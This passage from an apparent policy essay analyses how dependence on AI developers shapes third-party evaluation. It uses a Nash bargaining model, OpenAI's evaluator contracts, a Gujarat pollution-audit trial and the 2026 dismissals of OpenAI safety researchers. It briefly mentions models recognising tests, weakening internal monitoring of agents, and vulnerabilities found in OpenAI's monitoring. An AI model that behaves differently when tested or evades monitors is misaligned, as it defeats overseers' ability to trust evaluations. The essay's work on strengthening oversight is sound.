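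Auditing a whole company instead of one model, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, makes measurement harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the results. An auditor with a broader scope may therefore be less sure of any one finding.

A criterion can be too precise to check with the available measurements. Ayobami suggests replacing phrases like "significant uplift" with a list of things a model can demonstrably do. One of his examples is a research team that works more than twice as fast with the model as teams without it. One of METR's November estimates for Anthropic had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, so an auditor relying on it couldn't certify that the company was above or below that threshold.

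A rule can deal with this by specifying who has the burden of proof. On that estimate, Anthropic would have failed if a developer had to show that the whole interval was below two, but passed if a regulator had to show that the whole interval was above two. If legislators or negotiators don't specify the burden, whoever interprets the result will decide cases like this one.

Models can also become too capable for a test to measure, as happened with METR's time-horizon tasks. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Facebook's assessments covered two years at a time, whereas a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a finding that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack might lapse when the developer gives it new tools, or when researchers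 find that it can recognise the test. The developer will usually learn of either first, so the contract or law must also require it to tell the auditor.

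## How dependence on the developer shapes the terms

An auditor that learns about a model's new tools only if the developer mentions them depends on the developer for information, and often in other ways too. In the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026, the developer also chose the evaluator, and it can choose a different one next time. Some evaluators take money from the developer or do other business with it. An evaluator that depends on the developer in these ways may accept terms that a less dependent one would refuse.

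### Why the fallback decides the bargain

Suppose a developer and an evaluator negotiate only the share *x* of the evaluator's findings that it may publish without approval. At 0 the developer controls all publication, and at 1 the evaluator publishes freely. A review by a respected outsider is worth *B* to the developer because it reassures customers and officials. Free publication reduces the developer's payoff by *cx*, since findings outside its control could embarrass it, and increases the evaluator's payoff by *vx*. If the talks fail, the developer gets *d* and the evaluator gets nothing.

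In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargains like this one. The two sides settle on the outcome that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, where each side's gain is what it gets beyond its fallback. Here the product is:

(*B* − *cx* − *d*) × *vx*

The product is zero when *x* is 0, because the evaluator gains nothing, and zero again when *x* is (*B* − *d*)/*c*, because the developer might as well walk away. It is largest halfway between the two:

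*x* = (*B* − *d*) / 2*c*

The evaluator's *v* no longer appears, so in this model caring more about publication does not give an evaluator more freedom. The developer's fallback has a large effect, as the table shows using invented values of 10 for *B*, *c* and *v*.

| Situation | Developer's fallback (*d*) | Share published freely (*x*) | Developer gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer can release without a review** | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
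| **A more compliant evaluator is available** | 6 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| **The law forbids release without an audit** | −4 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the developer can't satisfy the law by hiring the compliant evaluator. If it can, as may happen with the Illinois audits, its fallback is 6 again and *x* drops back to 0.2.

The model also assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, that neither is more patient or a better negotiator, and that they always reach a deal when one would benefit both. They bargain over one term, and each extra finding reduces the developer's payoff by the same amount.

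The least realistic assumption is probably that *B* is fixed. Readers trust a report less if the developer controlled it, which makes the report less valuable to the developer too. If the credibility gained from free publication offset half of the developer's loss from it, the effective *c* would be 5, and *x* in the first row would rise from 0.5 to 1. A developer that wants to convince sceptics therefore has its own reason to let evaluators publish, which may be part of why Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings in October.

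Publicity can also make it harder for a developer to fall back on having no outside evaluators. ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced OpenAI into its November agreements, and that OpenAI admitted this. In its statement, OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. But going without outside evaluators would certainly have made OpenAI look worse after the attack on Hugging Face than a year earlier.

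### Evaluators who can't leave with their findings

An evaluator's alternatives to accepting a developer's terms can get worse once it has started work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts it was then using for pre-release tests. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their research. The contracts also required them to keep confidential the contract terms and anything they learned from an unreleased model.

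Under these clauses, an evaluator that quit because OpenAI had cut its access couldn't publish its results so far or the clause it objected to. The next evaluator to negotiate with OpenAI couldn't find out what terms the last one had obtained. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would care about the model.

OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it listed reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. The approval right therefore didn't stop evaluators from publishing, but any evaluator considering withdrawal knew that it could then publish nothing without OpenAI's approval. The 2026 agreements are better in this respect, since Apollo and Transluce have publicly described their terms and can report what OpenAI refused them.

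### A trial with pollution auditors

The strongest experimental evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. A plant that didn't could be closed, with its water and electricity cut off. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so it could choose a lenient one. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

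The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Of these, 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
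4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked plants that had chosen their own auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from the plants' chimneys and drains. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

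| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants** | 29% | About 5% |
| **Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Particulate readings that the colleges found just below the limit** | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came from how these firms got their work and didn't depend on finding more honest ones.

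Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of its actions against plants slightly above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the effect, which shrinks to 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest 0.5 percent of readings.

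Because the researchers tested the four changes as a package, their results don't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. Two years is also a short time, and the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

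### How far Gujarat resembles AI

Before the trial, plants in Gujarat had to be audited but could choose their own auditors, and the audits were close to worthless. This is good evidence that requiring an audit isn't enough, but weaker evidence about today's AI evaluators, who work for a handful of very visible companies and whose reputations depend on a few widely read reports. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but given the recent history of American finance, they doubt this is enough without a regulator.

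Nobody has caught an AI evaluator inventing results. Dependence on a developer is more likely to lead an evaluator to accept a narrow question or soften the wording of its findings, and a second measurement wouldn't reveal either one.

Two features of the trial would be difficult to copy in AI evaluation. An engineering college can measure the same chimney a week later with the same equipment, but researchers have no comparable instrument for deception in a model, so a fund couldn't easily pay evaluators for accuracy. The plants also cleaned up because the regulator could act on an honest report, whereas the published terms of OpenAI's agreements don't oblige the company to delay a model after an unfavorable report.

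### Money and other business

In the model, the evaluator's fallback was 0. If it is *e* instead, the solution becomes:

*x* = (*B* − *d*) / 2*c* + *e* / 2*v*

A consultancy that would lose other work worth 4 if it fell out with the developer has a fallback of −4. With the same invented values and a developer's fallback of 0, its *x* is 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the developer can also turn to a more compliant evaluator, *x* falls to 0, and the consultancy agrees to publish nothing without approval.

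Accenture could face this kind of pressure from Anthropic, which pays for Faculty's evaluation work. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group, which the evaluators' open letter would rule out. The group dates from a partnership announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic recognised the difficulty when it announced the evaluation work, writing that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources" (quoted in CNBC, 2026).

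There is no evidence that the business group has influenced Faculty. Accenture has enough other clients to survive without Anthropic, but size offers little protection against a client's influence. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned millions of dollars from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk losing a valuable client.

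OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that some declined. It said payment never depended on the results. That is an important safeguard, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again the next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might wonder whether its business was "going to dry up".

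An overseer's staff can also have conflicts of interest. Many people with the skills to evaluate advanced models used to work for the companies that build them, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to be hired by a developer later.

METR is an example of an evaluator that avoids much of this dependence on developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. If a developer offers poor terms, METR can do other research and still pay its staff. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and argued over the labels on its redactions, which an evaluator dependent on Anthropic's fees might have hesitated to do.

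But donors can't give METR access to an AI model. Despite METR's money and reputation, OpenAI let it examine only one training run. In the mathematical model, an evaluator with other projects worth 4 to it gets an *x* of only 0.4 if the developer has a compliant alternative. METR is also hard to imitate. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and most new evaluators can't expect to raise $71 million. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

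### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need help from the developer's employees, who depend on the developer for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

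Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property, and the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable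 to get it removed.

OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers after its investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

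Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI didn't say what the further breach was, which also makes the accusation hard for the researchers to disprove. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi was inclined to believe the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but accepted that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to say little about a dismissal.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. On 22 October METR reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out with a Redwood employee, had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agreement with METR followed in November. Korbak was still unimpressed. In a post on X quoted by NPR, he called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise".

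The dismissals can discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who hears that two colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR, and doesn't know what they did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, though his account of their fears is secondhand. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which was a reasonable request whatever happened.

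Apollo's list of approved contacts partly does that, but it gives everyone who isn't on it a new reason to keep quiet.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have known too little about them to say anything useful. But an evaluator that wants access to a company also has a reason not to criticise how the company treats its staff, even if no contract forbids it.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five companies. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so the fund could pay for many of them.

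An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set criteria for evaluators, rotate them between companies after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The plan would also penalize companies that retaliate against evaluators. After October, it would make sense to extend that protection to employees who answer an evaluator's questions.

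The bargaining model can separate the effect of payment from the effect of the choice of evaluator. Suppose a developer could use a compliant evaluator instead, and the current evaluator has other business to lose.

| Arrangement | Developer's fallback | Evaluator's fallback | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No reform** | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| **A common fund pays, and evaluators may do no other business with the developer** | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |
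| **The law requires a review and somebody else picks the evaluator** | −4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| **Both** | −4 | 0 | 0.7 |

With these numbers, taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer has a larger effect than changing who pays. Other numbers could reverse that order, but a fund that pays evaluators won't achieve much if developers can still deny them access.

In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves and the regulator told the plants to use the assigned auditors, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing. The Gujarat case therefore doesn't show that a fund financed by the industry would work. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. If contributions remained voluntary, the fund's managers might avoid sending a demanding evaluator to a company that provided a fifth of their budget. A compulsory levy would prevent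 companies from threatening to withdraw their contributions.

### Whether there are enough evaluators to assign

The main objection to random assignment is that few organisations are qualified. The number of auditors relative to companies doesn't look much worse in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. There are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, and far fewer leading developers than there were factories. But an AI evaluation can take much more staff time. An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months.

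The organisations are also specialised, so a fund would have to draw names separately for each field. SecureBio, for example, couldn't replace Goodfire in an analysis of a model's internals. Suppose three organisations can test a model's ability to help make biological weapons. If one has a contract with the developer and another has just hired two of the developer's former employees, the fund has only one left to draw.

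Developers would worry more about leaks to rivals if a lottery sent the same evaluator to OpenAI one year and Google the next. Rotation also wastes some of what evaluators learn, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in fields with high start-up costs.

The shortage may ease. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in funding. A reliable fund would encourage other firms to enter the field, although new firms might be the most willing to please a developer.

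Licensing could deal with the most compliant evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test AI companies against safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft, includes this idea. In September 2026, California's governor signed one bill creating a framework for such organisations and another setting up a register of AI auditors. The developer would still choose its evaluator from the licensed organisations. But if licensing made the most compliant evaluator a little stricter and reduced the developer's fallback from 6 to 3, *x* would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 for an evaluator with no other business to lose.

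Repeat checks need far fewer people than a full lottery. A developer could keep choosing its main evaluator, while a public body picked a second one to re-examine a random fifth of the transcripts and tests, the same share as in Gujarat. The first evaluator wouldn't know which fifth would be re-examined. The second would need access to the original records, so a law or the contract would have to guarantee that access before the work began.
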